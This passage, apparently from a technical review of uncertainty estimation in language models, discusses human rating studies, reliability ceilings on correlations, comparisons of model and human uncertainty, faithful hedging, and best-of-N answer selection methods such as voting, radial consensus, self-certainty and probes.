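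The check can't show which score is best. With 50 biographies, the 95% interval around a correlation of −0.69 runs from about −0.51 to −0.81. LUQ has the strongest Pearson correlation, while SelfCheckNLI narrowly has the strongest Spearman correlation. The gap between the top three scores and the bottom four is large enough to be convincing. The raters' instructions suggested Wikipedia as a source, and FActScore uses Wikipedia too, so some of the agreement between the raters and FActScore may come from the shared source. As in the larger test of LUQ, the fame of the people described may also account for part of the correlations.

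These studies include no comparable check of alignment scores computed as uncertainty, but one study compares model judges' ratings with people's in detail. In *Play Favorites*, Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025) had nine language models answer 596 prompts and then rate all 5,364 answers. Three trained human raters also rated every answer on six dimensions of quality, using the same three- to seven-point scales as the models.

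The table shows how well the raters agreed with each other. Like kappa, *Krippendorff's alpha* corrects for chance agreement. The last column compares the three raters' average ratings with those of a more experienced team on a random subset of 210 answers.

| Dimension | All three raters agree | Krippendorff's alpha | Correlation with expert team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 68% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
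| Completeness | 67% | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Logical correctness | 90% | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Faithfulness | 83% | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Conciseness | 88% | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Logical robustness | 87% | 0.14 | 0.23 |

The dimensions with the most agreement in the first column mostly have the lowest alpha, because almost all the answers were good on those dimensions. For example, if two raters each call 95 of 100 answers good and disagree on six, they agree on 94%, but chance alone would produce 90.5% agreement, so kappa is only 0.37. If each rater had called 50 answers good and they still disagreed on six, kappa would be 0.88. High raw agreement is therefore weak evidence that raters can tell good answers from bad ones when nearly all the answers get the same rating.

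The model judges' Spearman correlation with the human ratings was just over 0.4 for completeness and helpfulness, and lower for dimensions on which the human raters agreed less. The correlation between the two human teams was itself only 0.47 for completeness and 0.56 for helpfulness. Stronger judges, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had higher correlations overall. Spiliopoulou and colleagues conclude that the same dimensions are hard for people and for models. They acknowledge that the one-sided ratings also lower the correlations, because the scores vary little when nearly every answer gets the top mark.

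Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested whether judges favour their own answers by fitting a regression that predicts a judge's rating from the human rating, with a separate term for the judge's own answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated their own answers higher than the human ratings warranted, and GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own company. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers. Most of these effects were small, but a bias of about 0.02 was as large as the difference in rating between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

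This also matters for correctness labels because researchers often use a judge from the same family as the model they are testing. Santilli and colleagues, for instance, had one Qwen2.5 model judge another's answers. Their check against human judgements suggests this did little harm, though *Play Favorites* included no Qwen models.

Judges also gave higher ratings to longer answers, but this association effectively disappeared once the regression included the human ratings. People also rated longer answers higher, perhaps because those answers were more complete. An alignment score that rises with length may therefore accurately reflect people's preferences, but when a correctness label falls with length, as ROUGE-L does, the drop is usually an error.

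### How unreliable ratings limit a correlation

A single rating depends partly on the answer and partly on the rater's mood, attention and reading of the instructions. The *reliability* of a set of ratings is the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the answers. If the remaining variance is noise unrelated to the score, a standard result in the theory of measurement is

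expected correlation = true correlation × √( reliability of the ratings × reliability of the score )

If the ratings have a reliability of 0.64 and the score contains no noise, a score that followed the true quality of the answers perfectly would have an expected correlation of √0.64, or 0.80, with the ratings. A particular sample might give a higher figure by luck. An observed correlation of 0.60 would be three-quarters of the expected maximum, so the score would follow true quality more closely than 0.60 suggests.

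Most uncertainty scores contain noise of their own, because they depend on a handful of sampled answers. If the score also has a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling drops from 0.80 to 0.64. Drawing more samples raises the reliability of the score, and hiring more raters raises that of the ratings. For the average of k raters who are equally reliable,

reliability of the average = kR / (1 + (k − 1)R)

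where R is the reliability of one rater. The table shows the effect when R is 0.37.

| Raters per answer | Reliability of the average | Highest expected correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.92 |

These formulas can be applied to the results of Spiliopoulou and colleagues by treating alpha, as a rough approximation, as the reliability of a single rater. The average of three raters then has a reliability of 0.73 for helpfulness and 0.35 for conciseness, which puts the ceilings on a judge's correlation with that average at 0.85 and 0.59. A judge with a correlation of 0.3 would reach about half the ceiling on conciseness but only about a third on helpfulness.

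For LUQ, a similar calculation from the kappa of 0.793 gives a ceiling of about 0.96, so noise in the ratings explains little of the gap between LUQ's correlation of −0.69 and a perfect −1. Most of the rest must come from LUQ itself, including the noise in its samples.

The ceiling is valid only if the raters' errors are unrelated to the score. If tired raters give long answers high marks without reading them, and the score also favours long answers, the correlation can exceed the ceiling even if the score is poor. Dividing the observed correlation by the ceiling would inflate it further. The calculation also treats all disagreement between raters as noise, although on questions of taste some of it reflects real differences between people.

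### What a sound rating study needs

Raters should see the items in random order, each with the question, the answer and any sources needed to check it. They shouldn't see the uncertainty score, the model's name or anyone else's rating, since any of these could bias their judgement towards the result under test. They need to be allowed to look up factual claims. Instructions like those of Santilli and colleagues are suitable for testing a labelling method, but a study of whether answers are true can't rely on a reference answer that may be wrong.

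Each dimension needs its own rating scale. A single mark for overall quality would mix accuracy with tone and length, so a correlation with it wouldn't show which of them the uncertainty score tracked. At a minimum, raters should judge separately whether the claims are true, whether the answer follows the instructions and how much they like it. Researchers can then correlate every score with every scale. A factual score that correlates more strongly with liking than with truth is probably responding to style. A semantic score needs a different task because it describes how several answers relate to each other. For this task, raters should see pairs of answers and judge whether both give the same answer to the question.

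Several people should rate each answer, and the study should report both their raw agreement and their agreement corrected for chance. The answers should vary in quality, or the ratings will be as one-sided as those for conciseness in *Play Favorites*. Attention checks are also useful. Spiliopoulou and colleagues planted answers that belonged to other prompts, had their words in reverse order or were missing up to a third of their characters. They removed raters who repeatedly failed to give these answers low marks, and had other raters redo their work.

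A study with more answers can distinguish more finely between scores. With 50 independent answers, an observed correlation of 0.50 has a 95% interval from about 0.26 to 0.68, which narrows to about 0.43 to 0.56 with 500. Several answers to the same question aren't independent, so a program that estimates the interval by resampling should draw questions with all their answers, instead of single answers.

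To control for length, researchers can compare answers of similar length or calculate a *partial correlation*, which removes the part of a correlation that length can account for:

r = (r_SH − r_SL r_HL) / √( (1 − r_SL²)(1 − r_HL²) )

Suppose a confidence score has a correlation of 0.40 with human ratings and 0.60 with answer length, and the ratings have a correlation of 0.50 with length. The partial correlation between the score and the ratings, controlling for length, is then 0.14. A study should report both 0.40 and 0.14. If people value the extra detail in longer answers, 0.14 understates how useful the score is, and if they are impressed by length alone, 0.40 overstates it.

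Finally, a study should report correlations within questions as well as across them. A score can separate easy questions from hard ones and still rank the answers to each question in the wrong order, as in this invented example.

| Question | Answer | Confidence | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 1 | 0.90 | 7 |
| Easy | 2 | 0.85 | 8 |
| Easy | 3 | 0.80 | 9 |
| Hard | 1 | 0.40 | 2 |
| Hard | 2 | 0.35 | 3 |
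| Hard | 3 | 0.30 | 4 |

The Spearman correlation is 0.54 over all six answers but −1 within each question, so a program that returned the most confident answer would pick the worst one for both questions. Measuring the correlation within questions requires ratings of at least two answers to the same question. Santilli and colleagues collected ratings for only one answer per question, and Zhang and colleagues for one biography per person. A question-level score is the same for every answer to a question, so it can't correlate with ratings within questions.

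## Whether models are unsure where people are

An uncertainty score can predict a model's errors without matching how unsure people are. If a model multiplies large numbers correctly, a low score is appropriate even though most people would have to guess the answer. Conversely, when a model repeats a misconception that the public also holds with confidence, a low score matches human certainty but doesn't help identify the error. Human ratings of answers can't show whether a model and people are unsure about the same questions, because they don't measure how unsure people are.

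### Disagreement as a measure of doubt

Researchers usually measure human uncertainty from the answers that a group gave to a multiple-choice question. If p is the share of the group that chose each option and k is the number of options, the group's entropy is

H = −Σ p ln p / ln k

Dividing by ln k puts the result between 0, when everyone agrees, and 1, when the group splits evenly. The same formula applies to the probabilities a model gives to the option letters. In the table, a group and a model answer two invented survey questions with four options each.

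| Question | People | Model | Entropy, people | Entropy, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where would you most like to live? | 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% | 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| What matters most in a friend? | 85%, 10%, 3%, 2% | 5%, 90%, 3%, 2% | 0.40 | 0.31 |

The model's most probable answer differs from the group's most common answer on both questions, but its uncertainty follows the group's closely. To compare a model with people, researchers calculate the entropy of the model's answers and of the people's answers for many questions, then correlate the two.

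Group entropy measures disagreement, and people can disagree without being unsure. A question about the death penalty might split a group evenly although each person is certain. Response time measures individual doubt more directly, since people tend to answer more slowly when they are unsure, but few datasets record it.

### Three comparisons of models with people

In March 2025, Moore and colleagues compared eight uncertainty measures with group entropy on 38 opinion questions from the Pew Research Center, each answered by at least 5,079 people. They used LLaMa and Mistral models with up to 8 billion parameters and counted a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction as a match.

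Three measures passed for most models. *Top-k entropy* is the entropy of the k most probable next tokens, here ten. *Response frequency* is the probability of an option's letter. *Population variance* is how much that probability varies across 30 copies of the model, each with random parts switched off. Larger models matched people less well on top-k entropy and better on the other two. A combination of several measures predicted human entropy with a correlation of about 0.5 on questions left out of the fitting.

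The correlations are based on only 38 questions, so the evidence is weaker than the number of responses suggests. With 38 questions, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.3 runs from about −0.02 to 0.57. Moore and colleagues computed response frequency and population variance for each option instead of each question, so those two results seem closer to testing which answers people prefer than which questions divide them.

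Moore, Roberts and Watson published the second study, *Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, in August 2025. They tested ten LLaMa and Mistral models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on the original 38 questions and 2,998 opinion questions from the Roper Center, an archive of US surveys. Top-k entropy and *choice entropy*, which covers only the letters of the options, each correlated with human entropy at 0.5 or higher in every model. Model size made no apparent difference, so the larger study did not confirm the earlier decline in top-k entropy.

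The models' answers rarely matched people's opinions. Depending on the model, the top answer matched the public's on 27% to 43% of questions, compared with 26.5% for random choice. The models' rankings of the options were also close to random.

Part of the match in uncertainty may come from the number of options. The entropy formula printed in the August study doesn't divide by ln k, where k is the number of options, so an even split gives 0.69 for two options and 1.79 for six. If the researchers used the formula in that form, a model that always spread its probability evenly would have higher entropy on questions with more options. People's answers would too, so the two would correlate even if the model ignored the content of the questions.

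Moore and colleagues then tested whether the same measures predict errors on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each. Choice entropy did best, correlating mildly to moderately with correctness for nearly all models and subjects. Top-k entropy was less reliable, and one Mistral model was slightly more likely to be right when its top-k entropy was higher. The researchers also compared how often a model chose each letter with how often each letter was correct. This comparison is weak evidence of calibration, because a model could match those totals while getting every question wrong. They describe the evidence for calibration as "moderate to strong" in the abstract, but as weak though statistically significant in the conclusion.

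In *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (May 2026), Moore, Roberts and colleagues extended the comparison to questions with right answers. They tested 30 models from the LLaMa, Mistral, Gemma and Falcon families, ranging from 1 to 13 billion parameters. Half were base models and half were the same models after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow instructions in conversation.

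| Questions | Number | Human measure | Match with models |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, four options | 421 | Group entropy | Clearest, but weak to moderate |
| General knowledge, four options | 421 | Response time | Sporadic |
| Reading comprehension, four options | 504 | Group entropy | Sporadic |
| Opinions and preferences, several options | 8,724 | Group entropy | Consistent but very weak |
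| General knowledge, open | 421 | Response time | Almost none |

The very weak match on opinion questions conflicts with the correlations of at least 0.5 from August. This time the researchers adjusted entropy for the number of options, which may explain part of the drop. But the questions also came from a different source, based on the quiz show *Family Feud*, and the prompts included two worked examples with factual answers. Reanalysing the August data with adjusted entropy would help separate these explanations.

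The lack of a match on open questions may come from the human measure as well as the question format. The switch from four options to open questions also changed the human measure from entropy to response time, which had matched the models only sporadically even with four options.

Instruction tuning weakened the match with people on nearly every measure for the four-option general-knowledge questions. It also worsened the calibration of many measures, though a few became better calibrated on open questions. Model size had no consistent effect on the match with people, though larger models gave more correct answers.

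A model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output, predicted human uncertainty better than its output probabilities did. The researchers trained a linear regression on each layer's activations to predict group entropy. For Gemma 2 9B, the best layer reached a correlation of about 0.6, compared with at most 0.32 for measures based on output probabilities.

This comparison favours the activations, because the researchers fitted the regressions to human data and reported the best layer, but didn't fit the output measures to anything. The regressions could also have learned which topics people find difficult. The result shows that the activations contain information about human disagreement, but not that the model is unsure about the same questions.

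### Reading and using uncertainty phrases

Most people never see a model's token probabilities, only phrases such as "probably" or "I think", which they don't always interpret the same way. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) reviews experiments in which people took the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event was common. When the researchers held frequency constant, people also took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the event had more severe consequences.

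Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, combined data from four earlier publications into a table of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 human ratings per phrase. They prompted models to include such phrases in their answers and used the human ratings of those phrases as confidence scores. These scores predicted correctness better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and question set, the exception being GPT-4o on grade-school mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.41.

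Next, they fitted a new value for each phrase to best predict whether answers were correct, using 300 training questions per set. A penalty kept the values of similarly worded phrases close together. The fitted values raised the AUROC for GPT-4o on mathematics to about 0.6. The table compares some human values with those fitted to GPT-4o on science questions.

| Phrase | People | Fitted to GPT-4o |
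|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

Duan and colleagues conclude that models and people mean substantially different things by these phrases. But the fitted values describe whether answers containing a phrase tended to be correct, not how a model interprets the phrase. The values are also unstable. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, "not completely confident" has a value of 0.76 on science questions and 0.003 on medical ones. In the full list for GPT-4o, "very likely" has exactly the same value as "because" and "can", which suggests that the fit had too little data to tell them apart.

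Asking a model what probability a phrase conveys tests more directly how it interprets the phrase. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites earlier work in which models gave broadly human-like numbers, although the models' beliefs about the statement distorted the results. A model may therefore interpret "very likely" much as people do and still use it in answers that are often wrong. The fitted values are evidence about how models use phrases, so they don't contradict the earlier work.

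### Matching tone to confidence

A phrase can also misrepresent the model's own uncertainty. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, measured this by comparing how decisive each claim sounds with how consistently the model repeats it. For an answer with N claims, the faithfulness score is

F = 1 − (1/N) Σ | decisiveness − confidence |

Confidence is based on the share of 20 further samples that support the claim. A model judge rates decisiveness from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated with human perceptions at 0.67 on 300 short answers and 0.68 on 800 texts of various lengths, so it is a usable but imperfect substitute for human readers.

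Suppose an answer states one claim flatly (decisiveness 1.0, model confidence 0.9) and introduces another with "possibly" (decisiveness 0.5, model confidence 0.3). The score is 0.85. Without "possibly", the second claim's decisiveness would be 1.0 and the score would fall to 0.60.

Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on ten question sets and averaged the scores so that each level of confidence counted equally. Without an instruction to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. Many answers contained no hedging, even when the samples disagreed. The best of four simple instructions for each question set raised the averages to between 0.50 and 0.62.

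MetaFaith introduces a method of the same name, which uses a language model to write a more detailed instruction. The most effective version gives examples of hedging phrases and describes a model that is good at judging its own confidence. The method needs no training and improved average scores by up to 0.30 over no instruction. Human raters preferred its answers to those from a simple instruction 83% of the time.

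Hedging every claim equally could score as well as the best MetaFaith instructions, which reached 0.64 to 0.75 on PopQA for the four models in a detailed comparison. For answers with one claim, a model whose confidence levels were evenly spread would average 0.5 if it always sounded fully decisive, and 0.75 if it gave every claim a decisiveness of 0.5. The instructions could therefore have improved scores largely by making models hedge more often, rather than by helping them choose the right claims to hedge.

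A further test is consistent with this. When the researchers removed the description of good self-judgement but kept the hedging examples, about half to three-quarters of the gain over a simple instruction remained. A stronger test would be whether decisiveness rises with confidence. Liu and colleagues ran that test for the simple instructions and found mostly weak correlations.

Faithfulness is also a poor guide to truth, since an error stated without hedging gets a perfect score if every sample repeats it. Across question sets, faithfulness had mostly weak to moderate correlations with measures of calibration. Some methods designed to improve calibration made faithfulness much worse. One of them lowered GPT-4o-mini's faithfulness on PopQA from 0.57 to 0.13.

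Base models tended to score lower than their instruction-tuned versions, whereas Moore and colleagues found the opposite pattern when they compared models' uncertainty with human doubt. Both results can be true because instruction tuning can make a model better at hedging when asked while making its token probabilities less like human disagreement.

### Whether human doubt is a good target

The main argument for human-like uncertainty is that people could anticipate it. Moore and colleagues suggest that users could apply their expectations of other people to models, and so know which questions call for caution. They also give an example of how a mismatch might mislead, in which a model that is 60% certain might reasonably call itself "mostly certain", but a reader might take the phrase to mean about 90%.

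However, a model that matches people's uncertainty will also be confident where they are confidently wrong. Suppose 90% of a group believe that the capital of Australia is Sydney and the other 10% choose Canberra. With four options, the group's entropy is only 0.23, so a model that matched it would show little uncertainty even though most of the group was wrong. Users would benefit more from a model that was unsure when they were overconfident. Moore and colleagues also note that people and models with different uncertainties could compensate for each other's weaknesses. None of their three studies tested whether either matching or differing uncertainty leads to better decisions.

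The May 2026 study also reports that people were worse calibrated than most of the models on general-knowledge questions. People's average calibration errors were 0.21 to 0.23 with four options and 0.45 on open questions, while every model had an error of about 0.1 or less on at least one measure with four options. This comparison is unfair to people because the researchers calculated the human error separately for each question but grouped questions by confidence for the models, and grouping lets errors cancel out. If two questions both have a confidence of 0.7 and accuracies of 0.9 and 0.5, the average error is 0.2 when calculated separately and zero when grouped. The researchers also derived human confidence from entropy and response times instead of asking people how sure they were.

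Whatever those figures show, human doubt is a poor guide to factual errors, because many people can confidently share a misconception. Models have more reason to match human doubt on questions of taste, where a user may also want to know how much people disagree.

For factual questions, a model can be predictable even if its uncertainty differs from people's, as long as it uses hedging phrases the way people understand them. A model with a well-calibrated confidence of 0.6 could use "quite probable", which people rate at 0.60 in the table that Duan and colleagues compiled. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) takes this approach, using human ratings to choose a hedging phrase for each level of model confidence. The phrase is only as reliable as the confidence score behind it, and readers may interpret it differently when the stakes are high.

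## Using a model's uncertainty to choose among its answers

A program can use confidence scores to choose an answer as well as its wording. In *best-of-N selection*, it samples N candidate answers to a question, scores each one and returns the candidate with the highest confidence. No selection rule can exceed the *oracle accuracy*, the share of questions for which at least one candidate is right. Selection cannot help when all the candidates make the same mistake, and preference training can make this more common.

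### Good error detection, poor selection

An uncertainty score can detect errors well and still be useless for choosing among answers to the same question. Suppose a program has four candidate answers to each of two questions. All four answers to question one are right, and each has an uncertainty of 0.1. Question two has one right answer and three wrong ones, all with an uncertainty of 0.9, so the score cannot identify the right one.

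The five right answers and three wrong ones make 15 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The wrong answer has the higher uncertainty in 12 pairs and ties in the other three. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 13.5/15, or 0.90. But the program has no basis for choosing among the answers to question two. It will be right every time on question one and a quarter of the time on question two, for an average of 62.5%, the same as picking at random. The oracle accuracy is 100%.

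A small change to one number can make the same score perfect or harmful.

| Uncertainty of the right answer to question two | AUROC | Accuracy after selection |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 50% |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 62.5% |
| 0.85 | 1.00 | 100% |

The AUROC would hardly change between these three cases if the test set contained hundreds of easy questions. The *within-question AUROC* is a better guide to selection, because it compares right and wrong answers only when they belong to the same question. Its values in the table are 0, 0.5 and 1.

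Semantic entropy always behaves like the middle row, because it is a question-level score. Selection needs an answer-level score.

### Probabilities and votes

One simple rule is to return the candidate to which the model gives the highest probability. In the running example about the capital of Australia, six candidates name Sydney, three name Canberra and one names Melbourne. If the model answers in one word, the rule picks Sydney, which has a probability of 0.6. With longer answers, the result also depends on wording. If the model splits its 0.6 for Sydney evenly among six phrasings and its 0.3 for Canberra evenly between two, the rule picks a Canberra answer, because each Canberra phrasing has a probability of 0.15 and each Sydney phrasing has only 0.10. The rule would be right by luck in this case, and the same effect could make it reject a correct answer that most candidates give.

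*Majority voting*, also called self-consistency, returns the most common answer. Here it usually picks Sydney, and drawing more candidates makes this mistake more likely. If the model's probabilities for the three cities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the program breaks ties at random, Canberra wins with the following probabilities.

| Candidates | Chance that Canberra wins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 30% |
| 10 | 15% |
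| 50 | 1% |

Voting is therefore worse than a single random draw on this question. If Canberra and Sydney swapped probabilities, accuracy would approach 100% as the number of candidates grew. Over a set of questions, the accuracy of majority voting approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is right. Voting usually beats a single draw because models favour the right answer more often than they favour a particular wrong one.

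### The answer nearest the centre

Majority voting needs a program to recognise that two answers are the same. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Efficient Best-Of-N with Radial Consensus Score*, avoid this step. A sentence encoder turns each final answer into a list of numbers uᵢ, which the program scales to length one. It then calculates the weighted centre c of the N answers and returns the answer closest to it:

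c = Σ pᵢ uᵢ

distance of answer i = ‖ uᵢ − c ‖

The weights pᵢ add up to one. They can be equal, or they can depend on how often an answer occurs, how similar it is to the others, or the probability the model assigns to it.

Suppose that the encoder gives identical numbers to answers that name the same city and completely unrelated numbers to answers that name different cities. With equal weights, the distances from the centre are 0.51 for Sydney, 0.93 for Canberra and 1.12 for Melbourne, so the rule picks Sydney. For the rule to pick the correct answer, Canberra, over the majority answer, each Canberra answer would need more than twice the weight of each Sydney answer. Weighting answers by the model's probabilities could achieve this, but only if the model were more confident in its rarer answer.

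The method helps most when candidates give the same answer in different forms. In one example from Nguyen and colleagues, six of ten answers to a physics question gave the correct frequency, γB, but each was written differently, some with stray text after the formula. A vote over exact strings produced a ten-way tie, while the answer nearest the centre was correct.

They tested the method on science questions (SciQ and GPQA), arithmetic, grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) and formal logic. The table shows the average accuracy over these five sets for two of their five models, with ten candidate answers per question.

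| Rule | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| One answer by greedy decoding | 54% | 58% |
| Highest average token probability | 32% | 53% |
| Majority vote | 52% | 54% |
| Nearest the centre, equal weights | 57% | 57% |
| Nearest the centre, probability weights | 56% | 60% |
| Oracle | 80% | 79% |

The version with equal weights significantly outperformed majority voting in 15 of 25 combinations of model and question set. But for Llama3.2-3B, it did no better than greedy decoding, which requires generating only one answer.

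The majority vote here was probably weaker than it needed to be. On GSM8K, where every answer is a number, Qwen2.5-3B scored 65.0% with greedy decoding, 52.8% with voting and 65.8% with the centre rule. Differences in phrasing shouldn't split a vote on numbers if they are extracted cleanly. Nguyen and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and kept empty and garbled outputs, so part of the centre rule's gain may come from being less sensitive to poor extraction. A fairer comparison would use a vote over groups of equivalent answers, identified with the entailment tests used in semantic entropy.

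The researchers also tried 5, 20 and 40 candidates. The centre rule matched or beat the other methods each time, but on numerical and multiple-choice tasks its lead over voting shrank as the number of candidates grew. It kept its lead on GPQA, where correct answers can take many forms. When tested without token probabilities on Cohere's Command A model, the centre rule averaged 45.4% accuracy over four sets, compared with 44.2% for voting.

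According to the paper's analysis, if the candidates form two clusters and all have the same weight, the rule is guaranteed to find the right cluster only when that cluster contains more than half of the candidates. If most candidates are in the wrong cluster, the centre lies near the wrong answer and the rule fails.

### Self-certainty

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, score an answer by how far the model's next-token probabilities are from being equal. For an answer of n tokens and a vocabulary of V tokens,

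self-certainty = −(1 / nV) Σᵢ Σⱼ ln( V · p(j | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁) )

The first sum runs over positions in the answer and the second over every token in the vocabulary. If all tokens are equally likely, each logarithm is zero and so is the score. Suppose the vocabulary contains only Sydney, Canberra and Melbourne. Probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, respectively, give a self-certainty of 0.24, while probabilities of 0.60, 0.39 and 0.01 give 0.92. Sydney is equally likely in both cases, but Melbourne's probability falls from 0.10 to 0.01. The score therefore depends heavily on how improbable the unlikely tokens are.

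The formula doesn't use the probability of the token that the program drew, so after the words "The capital of Australia is", the contribution to the score is the same whether the next word is Sydney or Canberra. Two answers that share this opening can differ in self-certainty only through the words that follow the city. The Canberra answer could score higher if the model's predictions after the city were more certain than in the Sydney answer, which might happen in a long explanation but not in a one-word answer.

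This makes the score better suited to step-by-step reasoning, where an early mistake can make the model less certain later. Kang and colleagues tested it on mathematics and CRUXEval, where the task is to predict the output of short computer programs. The table gives accuracy for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 8 and 64 candidates.

| Rule | GSM8K, 8 | GSM8K, 64 | MATH, 8 | MATH, 64 | CRUXEval, 8 | CRUXEval, 64 |
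|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 82.1% | 82.1% | 49.1% | 49.1% | 42.9% | 42.9% |
| Highest self-certainty | 87.3% | 88.9% | 54.6% | 56.7% | 45.4% | 45.8% |
| Majority vote | 89.4% | 91.0% | 58.6% | 63.4% | 47.6% | 50.4% |
| Ranked vote | 89.5% | 91.0% | 58.9% | 64.1% | 47.9% | 50.9% |

Choosing by self-certainty is clearly more accurate than taking the first answer, but less accurate than majority voting in every column, by almost seven points on MATH with 64 candidates. The pattern was the same for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on MATH problems of medium difficulty, where self-certainty reached 84.1% and voting 87.6% with 64 candidates.

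The last row combines the two. A program ranks the candidates by self-certainty, and the candidate in place r casts

v(r) = (N − r + 1)^p

votes for its answer. With p = 0 this is ordinary majority voting, and with a very large p the top-ranked candidate decides alone. The table uses p = 1.2.

If the three Canberra answers took the top three ranks and Melbourne came fourth, Canberra would beat Sydney by 27 votes to 21 at p = 1. But Kang and colleagues suggest p = 0.3 for up to 16 candidate answers, and Sydney would then still win by 8.5 to 5.8. The combined rule corrects narrow wrong majorities more easily than large ones.

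The ranked vote averaged 56.5% and majority voting 56.2% across these three sets and LiveBench-Math, a set of recent mathematics problems. Kang and colleagues compared four values of p on the test questions themselves, and one did worse than majority voting, so the small gain depends partly on choosing p well.

Self-certainty is more useful for tasks where majority voting doesn't work, such as writing computer programs. A model's candidate programs are usually all different, so voting amounts to picking one at random. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, selecting by self-certainty beat greedy decoding for both models Kang and colleagues tried.

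### A probe on internal states

A model's internal activations might contain information about correctness that its output probabilities don't show. A *probe* is a small classifier that researchers train to extract it. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, studied two reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The probe takes in the activations h at the last token before the answer and computes

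confidence = 1 / (1 + exp( −(w·h + b) ))

Xi and colleagues fitted the weights w and the constant b on 10,000 TriviaQA questions, using another model's labels for whether each answer was right. They then tested the probe on 1,000 questions from each of four question sets, with ten answers per question.

The probe gave very reliable confidence scores. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, its expected calibration error was 0.015, compared with 0.178 for the confidence that the model stated in words. On EntityQuestions, a set of factual questions that the probe hadn't seen in training, the errors were 0.014 and 0.529, and the AUROCs were 0.91 and 0.81.

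When the researchers used the probe to pick the best candidate, however, it did about as well as majority voting, for every layer and every number of candidates. Its within-question AUROC was only 0.65 for Qwen3-14B and 0.64 for Ministral-3-8B, no better than that of answer frequency. The probe had mainly learned which questions a model can answer, as in the example with two questions.

A later experiment in the same study supports this explanation. Xi and colleagues trained models to state the probe's value as their confidence. In one version, each training answer had its own value, and in another, all answers to a question shared their average. The shared value gave lower calibration error on unfamiliar question sets (0.099 instead of 0.113 for Qwen3-14B, and 0.089 instead of 0.140 for Ministral-3-8B). If the differences between answers to one question had carried much reliable information,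 averaging them away should have made calibration worse.

To choose the right answer over the wrong majority in the Australian example, the probe would have to score a chain of thought that leads to Canberra higher than one that leads to Sydney. It is unlikely to do so when a model is consistently wrong. Xi and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B multiple-choice questions with the options in four different orders. When the model gave the same wrong answer in all four orders, the probe's average confidence was still 0.67.

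### The gap to the oracle

Xi and colleagues compared the probe, majority voting and the oracle, using 32 candidate answers per question. The table gives the accuracy for one of the two models. SimpleQA consists of difficult factual questions.

| Question set | Probe | Majority vote | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.778 | 0.771 | 0.879 |
| SimpleQA | 0.074 | 0.077 | 0.246 |

For 12% of the TriviaQA questions, none of the 32 candidates was right, so no selection rule could have helped. For another 10%, the model produced a right answer but the probe chose a wrong one. On SimpleQA, the candidates included a right answer for about a quarter of the questions, but both rules missed it for more than two-thirds of those.

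A within-question AUROC of 0.65 is too low to find a rare right answer. Suppose only one candidate is right, and the scores of right and wrong answers follow normal distributions with equal variance. The chance of picking the right answer is then as follows.

| Wrong candidates | AUROC of 0.65 | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 50% |
| 3 | 41% | 25% |
| 31 | 9% | 3% |

The gap to the oracle is an upper limit on what better selection could add, but some of that gap comes from luck rather than knowledge that the model fails to use. If a model has only a 1% chance of giving the right answer, at least one of 32 candidates will be right 28% of the time. On questions with four options, ten random guesses include the right option 94% of the time. The oracle accuracies of 71% and 74% that Nguyen and colleagues report for formal logic are therefore weak evidence of what the models know.

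A rule can close part of the gap by considering more than how often each answer appears. Sakai, Song and Larson (2026), in *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, drew 128 answers from Qwen3-1.7B to each of 12,032 multiple-choice questions in MMLU-Pro. They divided the 128 answers to each question into 16 groups of eight, and each group voted for its most common option. A group whose answers disagree keeps less of its vote and passes the rest to groups with similar reasoning, so a few unanimous groups can outweigh a larger number of divided ones.

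This raised accuracy from 40.7% with a majority vote to 42.2%. The oracle accuracy was 44.7%, so the method recovered 1.5 of the 4.0 points between majority voting and the oracle. But Sakai and colleagues counted a tied majority vote as wrong, and ties are possible with 16 groups. A rule that transfers fractions of votes rarely produces ties, so part of the gain may come from how the study scored ties. The oracle accuracy also counts only options that won at least one group. An oracle accuracy over all 128 answers can't be lower and is probably higher.

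Sakai and colleagues had little success with other signals. P(True), the model's estimate of the probability that an answer is true, had an AUROC of 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. They found no other method that closed the gap without labelled answers.

### One answer from several models

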